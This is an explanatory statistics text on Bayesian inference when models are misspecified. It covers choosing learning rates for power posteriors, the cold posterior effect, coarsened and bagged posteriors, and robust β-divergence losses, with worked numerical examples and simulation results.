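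Suppose a model estimates the means of two kinds of measurement and assumes a variance of 1 for both. If the true variances are 4 and 0.5, the posterior variance has to be four times as large for the first mean and half as large for the second for the posterior to be calibrated.

| w | Coverage for the mean with true variance 4 | Coverage for the mean with true variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | over 99.9% |
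| 1 | 67% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 51% | 95% |

No value of w gives 95% in both columns. With w = 0.25, the interval for the more precise measurement is 2.8 times as wide as it needs to be. Corrections that use the whole sandwich covariance avoid this problem.

### SafeBayes

In practice nobody knows the true variances, so w has to come from the data. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested a method called SafeBayes, which Grünwald had proposed two years earlier. It works as follows:

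1. List some values of w. In their main experiment these were 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8).
2. For each w, go through the data in order. Before each new observation, calculate the power posterior from the earlier ones.
3. Calculate the log loss of every parameter value on the new observation, and average these losses over the power posterior.
4. Add up the averages for each w, and choose the w with the smallest total.

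The third step is important because it averages the log losses of individual parameter values. Averaging the forecasts before taking the logarithm would amount to choosing w by its marginal likelihood, which gave values close to 1 in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments and did not help. The average log loss is at least as large as the log loss of the average forecast, and the gap is small only if the posterior is concentrated. SafeBayes therefore penalises a posterior that forecasts well only by mixing parameter values that individually forecast badly, whereas predictive posteriors reward such mixtures.

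Grünwald and van Ommen designed a regression in which this matters. The candidate models used between 0 and 50 predictors and assumed equal noise at every data point. In the true process, only four predictors affected the outcome. Each data point had a 50% chance of having every predictor and the outcome exactly zero, and otherwise had ordinary noise. The least wrong model has the right four predictors and coefficients, so a method that found it would predict well.

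Ordinary Bayesian inference favored models with too many predictors. Until about 100 observations, its predictions had around three times the squared error of the least wrong model, and it underestimated its own error. It eventually recovered, but took longer when 100 predictors were allowed. When the noise really was equal everywhere, it did very well with either number of predictors.

The points at zero cause the trouble. Regressions with many wrong coefficients all predict roughly zero when every predictor is zero, but they disagree elsewhere. The mixture of their forecasts is therefore narrow at zero and wide elsewhere, like the real noise. This gives the mixture a good log loss, even though its point predictions are poor.

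SafeBayes consistently chose learning rates below 1 and recovered quickly. It needed about twice as many observations to reach the same error as with a correct model, roughly as expected when half of the points carry almost no information. It did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the candidates included the truth. Leave-one-out cross-validation could also choose a good learning rate if it scored squared error, but it failed badly with log loss.

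Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen" and leave open whether the same thing happens in real data. The main theoretical guarantee for SafeBayes requires a limit on how much better one candidate can fit an observation than another, and normal regressions have no such limit. And it applies to the average of the posteriors at every sample size so far, not to the final posterior.

### Three other ways to choose w

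In 2017, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker proposed choosing w by matching the information that an update provides. They measure this information by how much an observation changes the slope of the log density, averaged over the prior. They set w so that the expected change with the real data equals the change that ordinary Bayes would produce if the least wrong model were true.

In the normal example with a true standard deviation of 2, suppose the prior is centred on the true mean and has a variance of 1. The rule then gives w = √(2/5), or 0.63, and the 95% interval covers the true mean about 78% of the time. With a prior variance of 100, w is 0.985 and the posterior hardly changes. No normal prior would bring w below 0.5 in this example, although the right value is 0.25.

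Lyddon and colleagues chose the weight w by matching the power posterior to a version of the Bayesian bootstrap. With one parameter, their rule gives w = V/J, the ratio of the average curvature of the log-likelihood to the variance of the score. In the normal example this is 0.25, the correct weight. With several parameters, the rule still gives a single weight for all of them, and the result can be worse than the ordinary posterior. In the example with two means, it gives w = 1.125. This makes the posterior narrower, and coverage for the mean whose interval was already too narrow falls from 67% to 64%.

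Syring and Martin choose w by targeting coverage directly. Their algorithm resamples the data many times, calculates a credible set from each new data set, and counts how many of these sets contain the estimate from the original data. It lowers w if too few do and raises w if too many do, repeating the process until the share is close to 95%. This is slow because it requires posterior calculations for many data sets and several values of w.

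### How well the chosen learning rates worked

Wu and Martin compared the four methods on simulated data. In the normal model with a misspecified variance, all four worked when the error was mild. When it was severe, coverage fell for SafeBayes and for Holmes and Walker's rule but stayed close to 95% for the other two.

They then simulated a regression with four predictors in which the noise level depended on one of them. In the most severe version, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 for the top 5% of that predictor's values, 0.10 for the middle 90% and 0.01 for the bottom 5%. Each result comes from 1,000 data sets.

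Another test used logistic regression to estimate how much a medical measurement, such as blood pressure, must improve before patients tend to report that a treatment worked. The true relationship was not a logistic curve. Each of these results comes from 500 data sets, again for the most severe version.

| Method | Average w, regression, 400 observations | Coverage, regression, 100 observations | Coverage, regression, 400 observations | Coverage, medical threshold, 100 observations | Coverage, medical threshold, 400 observations |
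|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.53 | 98% | 95% | 74% | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 0.78 | 87% | 84% | 75% | 29% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.89 | 80% | 81% | 73% | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 1.25 | 38% | 69% | 73% | 24% |

Syring and Martin's algorithm did best in the regression, as expected, because only it targets coverage. There is still no formal proof that it works. Lyddon and colleagues' rule gave an average w of 2.45 with 100 observations, which narrowed the intervals when they needed to be wider. The average fell as the sample grew, which suggests that much of the problem was a poor estimate of J from few observations. When the noise had heavy tails but did not depend on the predictors, the other three methods had coverage between 94% and 97%.

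In the medical example, every method got worse with more data. The least wrong logistic curve implies the wrong threshold, and a learning rate can widen the interval around that threshold but cannot move the threshold itself. Wu and Martin did better when they replaced the logistic model with a loss that counts wrongly classified patients. With this loss, Syring and Martin's algorithm had coverage between 93% and 97% in all settings, while SafeBayes had coverage of only 59% to 83%. In the most severe case with 400 observations, the intervals from Syring and Martin's algorithm were almost three times as long as those from the logistic model.

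### Forecasts hardly change

Changing w can correct the interval for a mean while barely changing the forecasts. In the normal example with 100 observations, the posterior predictive variance is 1 + 1/(100w), which is 1.01 for w = 1 and 1.04 for w = 0.25. The true variance is 4. A 95% prediction interval contains the next observation 67% of the time with w = 1 and 68% with w = 0.25.

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*. If the posterior concentrates and the model is reasonably smooth, the forecasts for all values of w in a fixed range approach the forecast of the single best-fitting parameter value, even if the model is wrong. In a simulation with a normal model, they varied w from 0.01 to 100, and forecast quality barely changed above a threshold that shrank as the sample grew.

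A lower w therefore can't correct forecasts that a wrong model makes too narrow. McLatchie and colleagues describe a proposal by Wu and Martin to raise the forecast density to the power w as well. In the normal example, w = 0.25 turns a normal density with variance 1 into one with variance 4, the correct variance. The correction is exact because the true distribution is also normal.

The learning rate w can matter for forecasts in small samples. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, three flips all land tails in 6.4% of cases, and someone with a very large w would be almost certain that the next flip will be tails. Grünwald and van Ommen's regression had up to 50 predictors, and the posterior had not yet concentrated, so a lower w could improve predictions a lot. But McLatchie and colleagues found that cross-validation is an unstable way to choose w. In small samples it mostly gave values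 of zero, which ignores the data, or infinity, which ignores the prior.

Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, suggest choosing w by comparing the observed data with data simulated from the power posterior. In their application, a moderate reduction in w improved predictions, but w = 0.4 made them worse because the data had too little influence on the estimates. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate* (2026) shows that this check gives the same result for every w in the normal linear model, so it can't be used to choose w there.

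Even with plenty of data, the learning rate w changes the width of the credible intervals and any decision that depends on them. For example, the buyer who has to match an unknown average requirement would place the same order with w = 0.25 as with the sandwich covariance. The learning rate also changes the odds between models.

### When more weight on the data helps

Researchers who work on neural networks have found the opposite problem. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights and averages its predictions over that distribution. In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported that such networks often predicted better when they sharpened the posterior by raising all of it, including the prior, to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1. This improvement is called the cold posterior effect. If the model and prior were right and the calculation exact,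 setting T below 1 should not help on average.

Laurence Aitchison suggested that the labels were the cause. Popular image collections often keep only images whose label several people agreed on. If a network gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.8, the probability that three people independently choose it is 0.8³, or 0.512. The correct likelihood for an image that all three labelled the same way is then the cube of the usual one, which corresponds to w = 3. In this account the data should get more weight because each label contains more information than the model assumes. With the device that enters coin flips twice, each entry contains less information than the model assumes.

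Other researchers blamed data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the same images, making it unclear how many observations there are. Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior, since nobody has a clear idea what probabilities to give millions of network weights. In 2021, Lorenzo Noci and colleagues found that artificial curation of labels, augmentation and a bad prior could each produce the effect. Yijie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that a misspecified model or prior leads to the effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning it fits even the training data too loosely.

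Recent work has not settled on one cause. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports a 2022 argument that the effect depends on the network's architecture and that changing how augmentation is used does not remove it for every model. *Priors Matter* (2025) examined networks that learn to play small versions of Atari games. Over 50 runs at each of five temperatures, the networks clearly played better at lower temperatures. The effect therefore also occurs without curated images, although here the network's predictions influence which data it collects next.

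Exact posteriors for large networks take too much computation, so researchers often use a mean-field approximation, which treats the network's weights as independent. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that this approximation can also make predictions too uncertain, and that a suitable temperature below 1 recovers the exact posterior's predictions in its examples.

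This can happen with two nearly identical predictors. The data determine the sum of their coefficients well but not the difference. If the off-diagonal entries of the posterior's precision matrix (the inverse of its covariance) are 0.95 times the diagonal ones, the approximation overstates the variance of the sum by a factor of 1.95 and understates the variance of the difference by a factor of 20. A temperature of about 0.51 corrects the variance of the sum, but the variance of the difference is then understated by a factor of about 39. The network would predict better on inputs like its training data and be even more overconfident on inputs where the two predictors differ.

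McLatchie and colleagues suggest that their theorem may describe the cold posterior effect, but the connection is loose. Under the theorem, temperature stops mattering once the posterior has concentrated, while the effect is a difference in performance between temperatures. They also note that Bayesian neural networks never meet the theorem's assumptions.

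## Does it help to resample the data or to ask only for an approximate match?

Suppose two laboratories each flip a fair coin 10,000 times and compare a model that puts the probability of heads at 0.4 with one that puts it at 0.6. In about 41% of such pairs, one laboratory will be more than 99% sure of 0.4 and the other more than 99% sure of 0.6. A fixed learning rate below 1 only delays such contradictions until the laboratories have more data.

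Two other methods, coarsening and bagging, do more to make posteriors reproducible, so that data sets from the same source lead to similar conclusions. Coarsening caps the data's influence on the posterior, and bagging averages the posteriors from many resampled versions of the data.

### Conditioning on an approximate match

Ordinary Bayesian inference conditions on the model having generated exactly the observed data. Miller and Dunson (2019), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, condition instead on the model having generated data close to the observed data. They imagine that the true parameter value produced idealised data, which a small disturbance of unknown form turned into the observed data.

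To measure closeness, they use the KL divergence D between the frequencies in the observed data and those in the idealised data, and require D to be smaller than a tolerance R. Nobody knows the right tolerance, so R has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The chance that R exceeds a given D is then e^(−αD), which gives

coarsened posterior ∝ prior(θ) × average of e^(−αD) over the data sets that θ could generate

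In a large sample, the idealised frequencies are close to the model's own probabilities. D is then roughly the divergence of the model from the observed frequencies, which equals the negative average log-likelihood plus a term that doesn't involve θ. So e^(−αD) is approximately proportional to the likelihood raised to the power α/n.

That can't be right for small samples, since a power above 1 would sharpen the posterior whenever n is less than α. Miller and Dunson (2015), in an early version of the paper, fix this by allowing for chance variation in the idealised data. Their frequencies vary around the model's probabilities with a variance proportional to 1/n, while e^(−αD) has roughly the shape of a normal density with a variance proportional to 1/α. Averaging one over the other adds the two variances. The ordinary likelihood has only the 1/n part, so the power that widens it by the right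 amount is

(1/n) ÷ (1/n + 1/α) = α/(α + n)

The n observations therefore count as only nα/(α + n). With α = 100, this effective sample size is 50 for n = 100 and 99 for n = 10,000, and it never reaches 100. The derivation assumes a finite number of possible outcomes and is only heuristic for continuous data, but the 2019 paper proves that the approximation is good when n is much larger or much smaller than α.

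For the fair coin with n = 10,000 and α = 100, the power is 0.0099. Each surplus head adds 0.004 nats to the log odds instead of 0.405, and the posterior probability of either model stays between about 0.31 and 0.69 in 95% of repetitions. After a million flips, the range is 0.48 to 0.52. The probabilities approach one half, as Autzen wanted in such a case.

If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the 0.6 model is slightly less wrong, and its coarsened probability approaches about 0.69 instead of 1. But coarsening doesn't help much if every candidate is far from the truth. For a fair coin with candidates 0.1 and 0.2, the odds on 0.2 still approach about three trillion to one. Under the exponential distribution for R, a disturbance big enough to turn the 0.2 model's data into fair flips had a prior probability of about two in ten billion. The posterior is still conditioned on such a disturbance,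 because the 0.1 model would need an even bigger one.

### How much error to tolerate

Coarsening is most useful for deciding how complex a model should be. In a large sample of size n, each extra parameter lowers a model's log marginal likelihood by about ½ ln n, but any improvement in fit raises it by an amount proportional to n. With enough data, even a trivial distortion therefore justifies extra parameters. If the effective sample size is capped, the penalty can still outweigh such small improvements.

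Miller and Dunson tested the coarsened posterior on data from a mixture of two normal components that they had slightly distorted. The candidate models were mixtures of up to 20 normal components. As the sample grew to 20,000, the ordinary posterior favored more and more components to fit the distortion, while the coarsened posterior strongly supported two at every sample size. When the data came from a distorted mixture of four components, the ordinary posterior again favored too many, and the coarsened posterior supported four.

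They chose α by plotting the fit (the average log-likelihood under the posterior) against the average number of groups containing more than 2% of the points, for a range of α values. As α rises, the fit at first improves quickly with few groups, then levels off while the number of groups grows. They picked α at the bend, which was 800 for the data with two groups and 2,000 for the data with four.

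An analyst with some idea of the size of the error can use it to set α instead. For example, suppose we want to know whether a coin is fair or has some other probability of heads, and we want to ignore errors that shift the share of heads by about 0.02. Miller and Dunson's formula gives α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. With equal priors and a very long run, the coarsened probability that the coin is fair settles near 96% if heads come up 51% of the time, and near 0.3% if they come up 56% of the time. The ordinary posterior probability that the coin is fair is close to zero in both cases.

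Miller and Dunson's main application was sorting blood cells into types from measurements of each cell. Cell types form clusters that are not normally distributed, and experts often draw the boundaries by hand. Miller and Dunson used 12 data sets from transplant patients, chose α = 200 because it agreed best with the experts on six of them, and tested it on the other six. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the experts, the ordinary posterior scored between 0.45 and 0.62. The coarsened version scored between 0.88 and 0.998 on five data sets and 0.67 on the sixth. In one data set where the expert identified three types, the ordinary posterior typically found 13 sizeable clusters.

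This is good evidence that coarsening can recover groups that people recognise, but the researchers had expert labels to guide their choice of α, and many analysts have none. The choice also affected the results, as raising α to 500 on the data set that scored 0.67 increased the score to 0.94.

The 2015 version shows how much the results can depend on α. In a regression of birth weight on 71 variables for 2,379 infants, the ordinary posterior used about ten variables. With α = 100, which allows for errors of roughly 45 grams, the coarsened posterior typically used only the baby's length. With α = 500, or about 20 grams, it added the mother's weight at delivery and, with less certainty, the length of the pregnancy. Miller and Dunson reported the whole range of results without choosing one, which seems right when nobody knows the size of the error.

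### Averaging over resampled data sets

Miller and Dunson also suggested in 2015 that one might approximate a coarsened posterior by combining the posteriors from random subsets of the data, but did not pursue it. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, does something similar:

1. Draw M observations at random from the N in the data, with replacement.
2. Calculate the ordinary posterior from this new data set.
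3. Repeat this many times and average the posteriors.

The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where researchers already used the bootstrap to measure clade support. According to Huggins and Miller's *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (2020), Waddell, Kishino and Ota suggested it in 2002, mainly to speed up the comparison of trees, and Douady and colleagues used it in 2003 to compare Bayesian and bootstrap results. Peter Bühlmann proposed it independently in 2014 and named it BayesBag. His version simulated the new data sets from the fitted model, which helps little if the model is wrong, because the simulated data reproduce the model's errors.

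In the earlier example of a coin that landed heads 5,060 times in 10,000 flips, the ordinary posterior puts almost all its probability on the 0.6 model. Resampled data sets of the same size have 120 more heads than tails on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so tails outnumber heads in about 12% of them. Each resampled data set gives a posterior that puts nearly all its probability on one model or the other, and averaging these posteriors gives the 0.6 model a probability of about 0.88.

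Huggins and Miller proved that if two models are equally wrong and M = N, the bagged probability of either model in a large sample is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, instead of ending up near one extreme. Among pairs of laboratories with fair coins, only about one in 5,000 would then reach opposite conclusions, each with more than 99% certainty. If M grows more slowly than N, but faster than √N, the bagged probability approaches one half.

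Bagging also helps when one model is slightly better. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the ordinary posterior after 10,000 flips puts nearly all its probability on the worse model, 0.4, in about 2% of repetitions. Huggins and Miller's formula implies that the bagged posterior with M = N gives the 0.4 model more than 90% probability in about one repetition in 2,000.

They also simulated regressions in which the outcome depended on the cubes of one or two predictors, while the candidate models were linear, and they analysed real data, including DNA sequences. Across these experiments, the bagged posterior was more stable when all the models were wrong, and more reliably gave high probability to the best ones. When one of the models was correct, the bagged posterior's probabilities were slightly further from 0 and 1 than necessary.

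Resampling takes more computing time. Huggins and Miller found that about 100 resampled data sets were enough when M = N, so the analyst computes about 100 posteriors instead of one, although separate computers can do this in parallel.

### The width of a bagged posterior

For a continuous parameter, a bagged posterior has two sources of spread. Each resampled data set gives a posterior with variance V⁻¹/M, where V is the average curvature of the log-likelihood. The centres of these posteriors also vary from one resampled data set to the next, with approximately the sandwich variance V⁻¹JV⁻¹/M. Averaging the posteriors adds the two:

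bagged variance ≈ (V⁻¹ + V⁻¹JV⁻¹)/M

If the model is correct, J equals V, so with M = N the variance is twice what it should be. Huggins and Miller had already pointed out in *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors* (2019) that M = 2N gives the correct variance in this case. The table shows the large-sample coverage of 95% credible intervals for a mean when the model assumes a standard deviation of 1.

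| True standard deviation | Ordinary posterior | Bagged, M = N | Bagged, M = 2N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| 2 | 67% | 97% | 88% |
| 10 | 16% | 95% | 84% |

With M = N, the intervals are never too narrow, and their coverage is closer to 95% the more overconfident the original posterior was. Bagging also makes results reproducible. If the true standard deviation is 10, the ordinary 95% intervals from two data sets of 100 observations overlap only 22% of the time, while the bagged intervals overlap 99% of the time. *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (2023) proves a Bernstein–von Mises theorem for bagged posteriors with this variance.

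*Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023), which advocates a posterior built from the score, objects that a bagged posterior can have too much or too little coverage depending on M, the size of the resampled data sets. *Variational bagging* (2025) suggests choosing M so that the bagged posterior's variance approximates the sandwich variance. When the true standard deviation is 2, that would be M = 1.25N. With several parameters, usually no single M suits them all, but M = N makes the posterior for each too wide rather than too narrow.

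Comparing the bagged and ordinary posteriors also gives a measure of how badly the model is wrong. Huggins and Miller's mismatch index is

1 − 2N·v / (M·v*)

where v is the ordinary posterior variance and v* the bagged one. It is about 0 if the model is correct, positive if the ordinary posterior is overconfident and negative if it is too cautious. (They leave it undefined if M·v* is no larger than N·v.) In the normal example, it is 0.6 if the true standard deviation is 2 and −0.6 if it is 0.5.

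As rough guidelines, Huggins and Miller recommend M = N^0.95 for comparing models, or N^0.75 if the index is above 0.3 and there are plenty of data. With 10,000 observations, M would be about 6,300 or 1,000, respectively.

### Sampling error and systematic error

Bagging relies on the data for information about the error. It can correct the posterior when the estimate varies more between data sets than the model implies, but it can't detect an error that affects every data set in the same way. Coarsening assumes the data may be systematically off by an amount the analyst specifies.

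The treatment has no effect, but a missing variable makes its pseudo-true effect 0.1, and each observation has a standard deviation of 1. Miller and Dunson suggest α = 2σ²/δ² for an error of size δ and noise with standard deviation σ, which gives α = 200 here. The table shows how often a 95% interval contains the real effect of zero.

| Observations | Ordinary posterior | Bagged, M = N | Coarsened, α = 200 |
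|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 96% | 92% |
| 400 | 48% | 78% | 92% |
| 1,600 | 2% | 11% | 97% |

The coarsened interval works because its half-width never falls below 0.139, which is more than the error of 0.1. The method depends on guessing the size of the error correctly. If the pseudo-true effect were 0.2 and α were still 200, coverage with 1,600 observations would be about 2%. Miller and Dunson give no guarantee about coverage, and they note that too small an α makes credible sets too wide and models too simple.

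Coarsening also gives wider intervals than necessary in large samples when the model is wrong only about the sampling variance. With 100 observations and a true standard deviation of 2, α = 33 gives the right interval for the mean. With 10,000 observations and the same α, the interval extends 0.34 on either side of the average, when 0.04 would be enough. Bagging does better here because its intervals keep shrinking as data accumulate.

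But bagging individual observations misses dependence between them. If neighbouring observations have a correlation of 0.5, bagging with M = N raises coverage only from 74% to 89%. Resampling whole blocks of a time series should help. Huggins and Miller discuss this for model comparison but leave the theory to future work.

Both methods also give up order-coherence. Suppose α = 100 and an analyst coarsens 10,000 observations in two batches of 5,000, using the first result as the prior for the second. The data then count as about 196 observations, instead of the 99 they would count as if coarsened all at once. Miller and Dunson acknowledge this and point to Jeffrey conditionalisation, a more general rule for updating beliefs on partial information.

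The results of both methods can depend as much on their settings as on the data. For the coin with 5,060 heads in 10,000 flips, the coarsened probability of the 0.6 model is 0.62 with α = 100 and 0.99 with α = 1,000. The bagged probability is 0.88 with M = 10,000 and about 0.65 with M = 1,000. People can at least argue about α, because it represents how large an error they expect. For comparing models, M is mainly a choice about how cautious to be.

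## Can another measure of fit replace the likelihood?

Coarsening, bagging and a lower learning rate all keep the log-likelihood as the measure of fit, so they remain sensitive to extreme observations. Ten readings illustrate the problem. Nine are −1, −0.7, −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, which average zero, and the tenth is an outlier at 10. The model is a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1. The prior for the mean is normal, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10.

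The posterior mean is 1.00, and the 95% credible interval runs from 0.38 to 1.62. Nine readings out of ten favour a mean of 0 over a mean of 1, by a combined 4.5 nats, but the tenth favours 1 over 0 by 9.5. (If the model also estimates the standard deviation, the interval widens enough to include zero, but the estimated standard deviation is then about 3, although nine readings lie within 1 of zero.)

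Log loss has no upper limit, so a single corrupted observation can pull the posterior arbitrarily far from the truth, as *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (2026) points out. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, note that people find the probabilities of rare events hardest to specify, so the least wrong model under log loss depends most on the least trustworthy part of the model.

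When every candidate model is wrong, ordinary Bayesian updating can give different answers under two very similar models. In *On the Stability of General Bayesian Inference*, Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2023) simulated 1,000 observations, 90% from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and 10% from one with mean 5 and standard deviation 3. They fitted a normal model and a heavier-tailed Student-t model with matching quartiles. The two models' probabilities for any event differ by at most about 0.043, but their ordinary posteriors gave clearly different forecasts. The normal model that fits best by the likelihood has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 2, which describes neither group of observations.

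### Down-weighting by the model's own density

A generalised posterior can use a loss other than log loss. The most common choice comes from the density power divergence, also called the β-divergence, which Ayanendranath Basu and colleagues introduced in 1998. The loss of parameter value θ on observation x is

ℓ(θ, x) = −(1/β) f(x; θ)^β + (1/(1 + β)) ∫ f(z; θ)^(1+β) dz

where f is the model's density and β is a positive number. The first term rewards a model for giving x a high density. The second keeps the model from winning by squeezing all its density onto a few points. Together they make a proper scoring rule, so if the model class contains the truth, the truth has the lowest expected loss. As β approaches zero, the loss becomes log loss plus a constant.

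Under log loss, an observation's pull on the parameter equals its score. The new loss multiplies that pull by f(x; θ)^β, so an observation that is improbable under the model pulls less. In the normal model with standard deviation 1, a reading at distance d from the mean has a weight of e^(−βd²/2) relative to a reading at the mean. With β = 0.5, the weight is 0.78 at a distance of 1, 0.37 at 2, 0.11 at 3 and about one in 72 billion at 10.

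The table shows the posterior mean for the same nine readings and different values of the tenth.

| Tenth reading | Ordinary posterior mean | Posterior mean with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.50 | below 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.00 | below 0.01 |

A reading has the most influence when it is 1/√β standard deviations from the mean, here about 1.4, and less influence beyond that. This means nobody has to decide in advance which readings are outliers.

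The loss also limits how much any one reading can contribute. In this example, a single reading can never favour one mean over another by more than 1.26 nats. As a result, far from the data the posterior has the same shape as the prior. With a flat prior over all real numbers, the posterior could not be scaled to add up to one. Jewson and colleagues therefore warn that bounded losses require more care with the prior.

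### Two tests

Jeremias Knoblauch and two colleagues applied this loss to changepoint detection, which looks for moments when a series of measurements starts to behave differently. After each new observation, the standard Bayesian algorithm compares the probability that the current regime continues with the probability that a new one has just begun. Little is known about the new regime, so its forecast is wide, and an outlier nearly always fits it better than the current regime's narrower forecast.

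Suppose the forecast is a normal distribution with mean 0, and its standard deviation is 1 under the current regime and 10 under a new one. The prior probability of a change is 1%. With log loss, a single reading of 6 makes the odds about 55,000 to 1 that the regime has changed. If the β-divergence loss with β = 0.5 replaces log loss, the odds are about 54 to 1 against a change. Several readings near 6 in a row can still lead to a detected change.

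*Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2018) compares the standard and robust versions of the algorithm on a commonly used series of measurements from a borehole. With one common rule for declaring changes, more than 90% of the changes the standard version declared were false. With a more careful rule, it still wrongly labelled eight outliers as changes, a false discovery rate above 40%. The robust version mislabelled none, and its squared prediction error was 10% lower.

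They then analysed nitrogen oxide levels at 29 stations in London. The robust version found one change, at the introduction of the congestion charge in February 2003, while over 90% of the standard version's changes were false by their count. That count depends on the researchers' judgement, because no one knows the true changepoints in air pollution data. The robust version also improved the average one-step-ahead predictive likelihood by 10%, a measure that does not depend on that judgement.

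Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026) tested much heavier contamination in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*. They simulated regressions with 1,000 observations and added 6 noise standard deviations to the outcome in up to 40% of cases. They made 30 data sets for each level of contamination and measured prediction error on clean data, where the best possible value is about 1. At 40% contamination, the average error was 2.60 for the ordinary posterior and 2.32 for a Student-t model, while the robust posteriors stayed near 1.

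The method also estimates ε, the share of the data that is contaminated, by multiplying the model's density by 1 − ε and inferring ε along with the other parameters. If 20% of the readings lie where the model's density is almost zero, the average of f^β over the data is only about 80% of the value expected under the model, and the method estimates ε from this shortfall. When the true share was 40%, the estimates averaged 39.9%. When there was no contamination, they still averaged 3.5% in the regressions and about 6% in another experiment.

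The results were less consistent on real data. Fujisawa and colleagues shifted a random 20% of the training outcomes in three data sets by about six standard deviations. On two of them, the robust posterior cut the prediction error by 40% or more and improved the log loss. On California house prices, the average error fell from 1.57 to 0.97, but the error varied widely across five random splits of the data, and the average log loss was slightly worse than the ordinary posterior's.

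The simulated contamination was easy to separate from the rest of the data, which is when their theory predicts small bias. If 20% of readings come from a normal distribution shifted by 6, and the rest from one centred on zero, the ordinary posterior for the mean concentrates on 1.2 and the posterior with β = 0.5 on about 0.004. If the shift is 1, they concentrate on 0.20 and 0.18, so the new loss gives almost no protection against errors that look like ordinary data.

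### Other measures of fit

The γ-divergence uses the same powers of the density but combines them in a ratio, so multiplying the model's density by a constant doesn't change the divergence. If 40% of the data are distant outliers, the rest look like the model's density multiplied by 0.6, and the best-fitting parameter is almost the same as it would be without the outliers.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the model is within ε of the truth by this measure and utilities lie between 0 and 1, the decision that is best under the model has an expected utility within 2ε of the best achievable. The Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the densities, is small exactly when the total variation distance is small, and is easier to calculate. Both measures require an estimate of the data's density,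 which is hard to get in many dimensions. The estimate also changes when new data arrive, so updating is no longer order-coherent.

Other measures help when nobody can compute the likelihood. Many models specify a density only up to a constant that depends on the parameter and is too expensive to calculate. The Fisher divergence avoids the constant by comparing the slopes of the log densities with respect to the data. For a one-dimensional observation, its loss is

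½ (d ln f/dx)² + d²ln f/dx²

and the constant disappears when one takes the slope. Wang and colleagues derive the equations for their reweighting method from this loss, which is why their posterior needs neither the constant nor a learning rate.

The Fisher divergence is not automatically robust. In the normal model with standard deviation 1, its loss is ½(x − θ)² − 1, which equals log loss apart from a constant, so the reading of 10 would still move the posterior mean to 1.00. Researchers make it robust by giving distant observations less weight.

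| Measure | What it needs | Effect of one extreme outlier | Usable without a computable likelihood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Model density | Unlimited | No |
| β- and γ-divergence | Model density and the integral of a power of it | Limited | No |
| Hellinger, total variation | Model density and an estimate of the data's density | Limited | No |
| Fisher divergence | Slope of the log density | Can be unlimited | Yes, if only the constant is missing |
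| Kernel Stein discrepancy | Slope of the log density and a measure of similarity between points | Limited with suitable weights | Yes, if only the constant is missing |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Simulations from the model and a measure of similarity between points | Limited if the similarity is bounded | Yes |

### What the change costs

Changing the loss can change the quantity that the posterior estimates. If the data follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the model is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the ordinary posterior concentrates on 1. The robust posterior with β = 0.5 concentrates on about 0.78, because its loss discounts the long upper tail. The average cost of a hurricane depends heavily on the worst ones, so a robust posterior from a normal model fitted to hurricane costs would concentrate on a value below the average.

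Sometimes the new target is the better one. In the earlier example of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, the 0.6 model has a lower log loss than the 0.02 model, although the 0.02 model is much better for guessing flips. With β = 1, the loss is equivalent to squared error and favors the 0.02 model. With β = 0.5, it still favors the 0.6 model, so which model counts as least wrong depends on β.

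Statisticians have chosen β to minimise either the estimated error of the parameters or the effect of replacing one observation. Knoblauch and colleagues start from the distance at which an observation should have the most influence, then adjust β to improve predictions as data arrive. In the 2023 paper, Jewson and colleagues suggest that users choose β by deciding how far the model's probabilities might be from the ones they believe, and how much of that error they can accept in the forecasts. In their simulation with 10% outliers, the normal and Student-t models gave nearly the same forecasts at every β they tried from 0.2 upwards (1.2 in their notation, which adds 1). Fujisawa and colleagues fixed the power in advance in each experiment and list choosing it from data as an open problem.

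A larger β wastes information when the model is correct. For the mean of a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, matching the precision of the ordinary estimate takes about 1% more observations with β = 0.1, 19% more with β = 0.5 and 54% more with β = 1.

The same β discards far more of the data when each observation has many dimensions. A typical draw from a standard normal distribution in 29 dimensions lies about √29 from the centre. With β = 0.5 its weight is 0.0007, so nearly every observation is treated as an outlier. Knoblauch and colleagues therefore started from β = 0.005 for the 29 London stations, compared with 0.05 for a single series.

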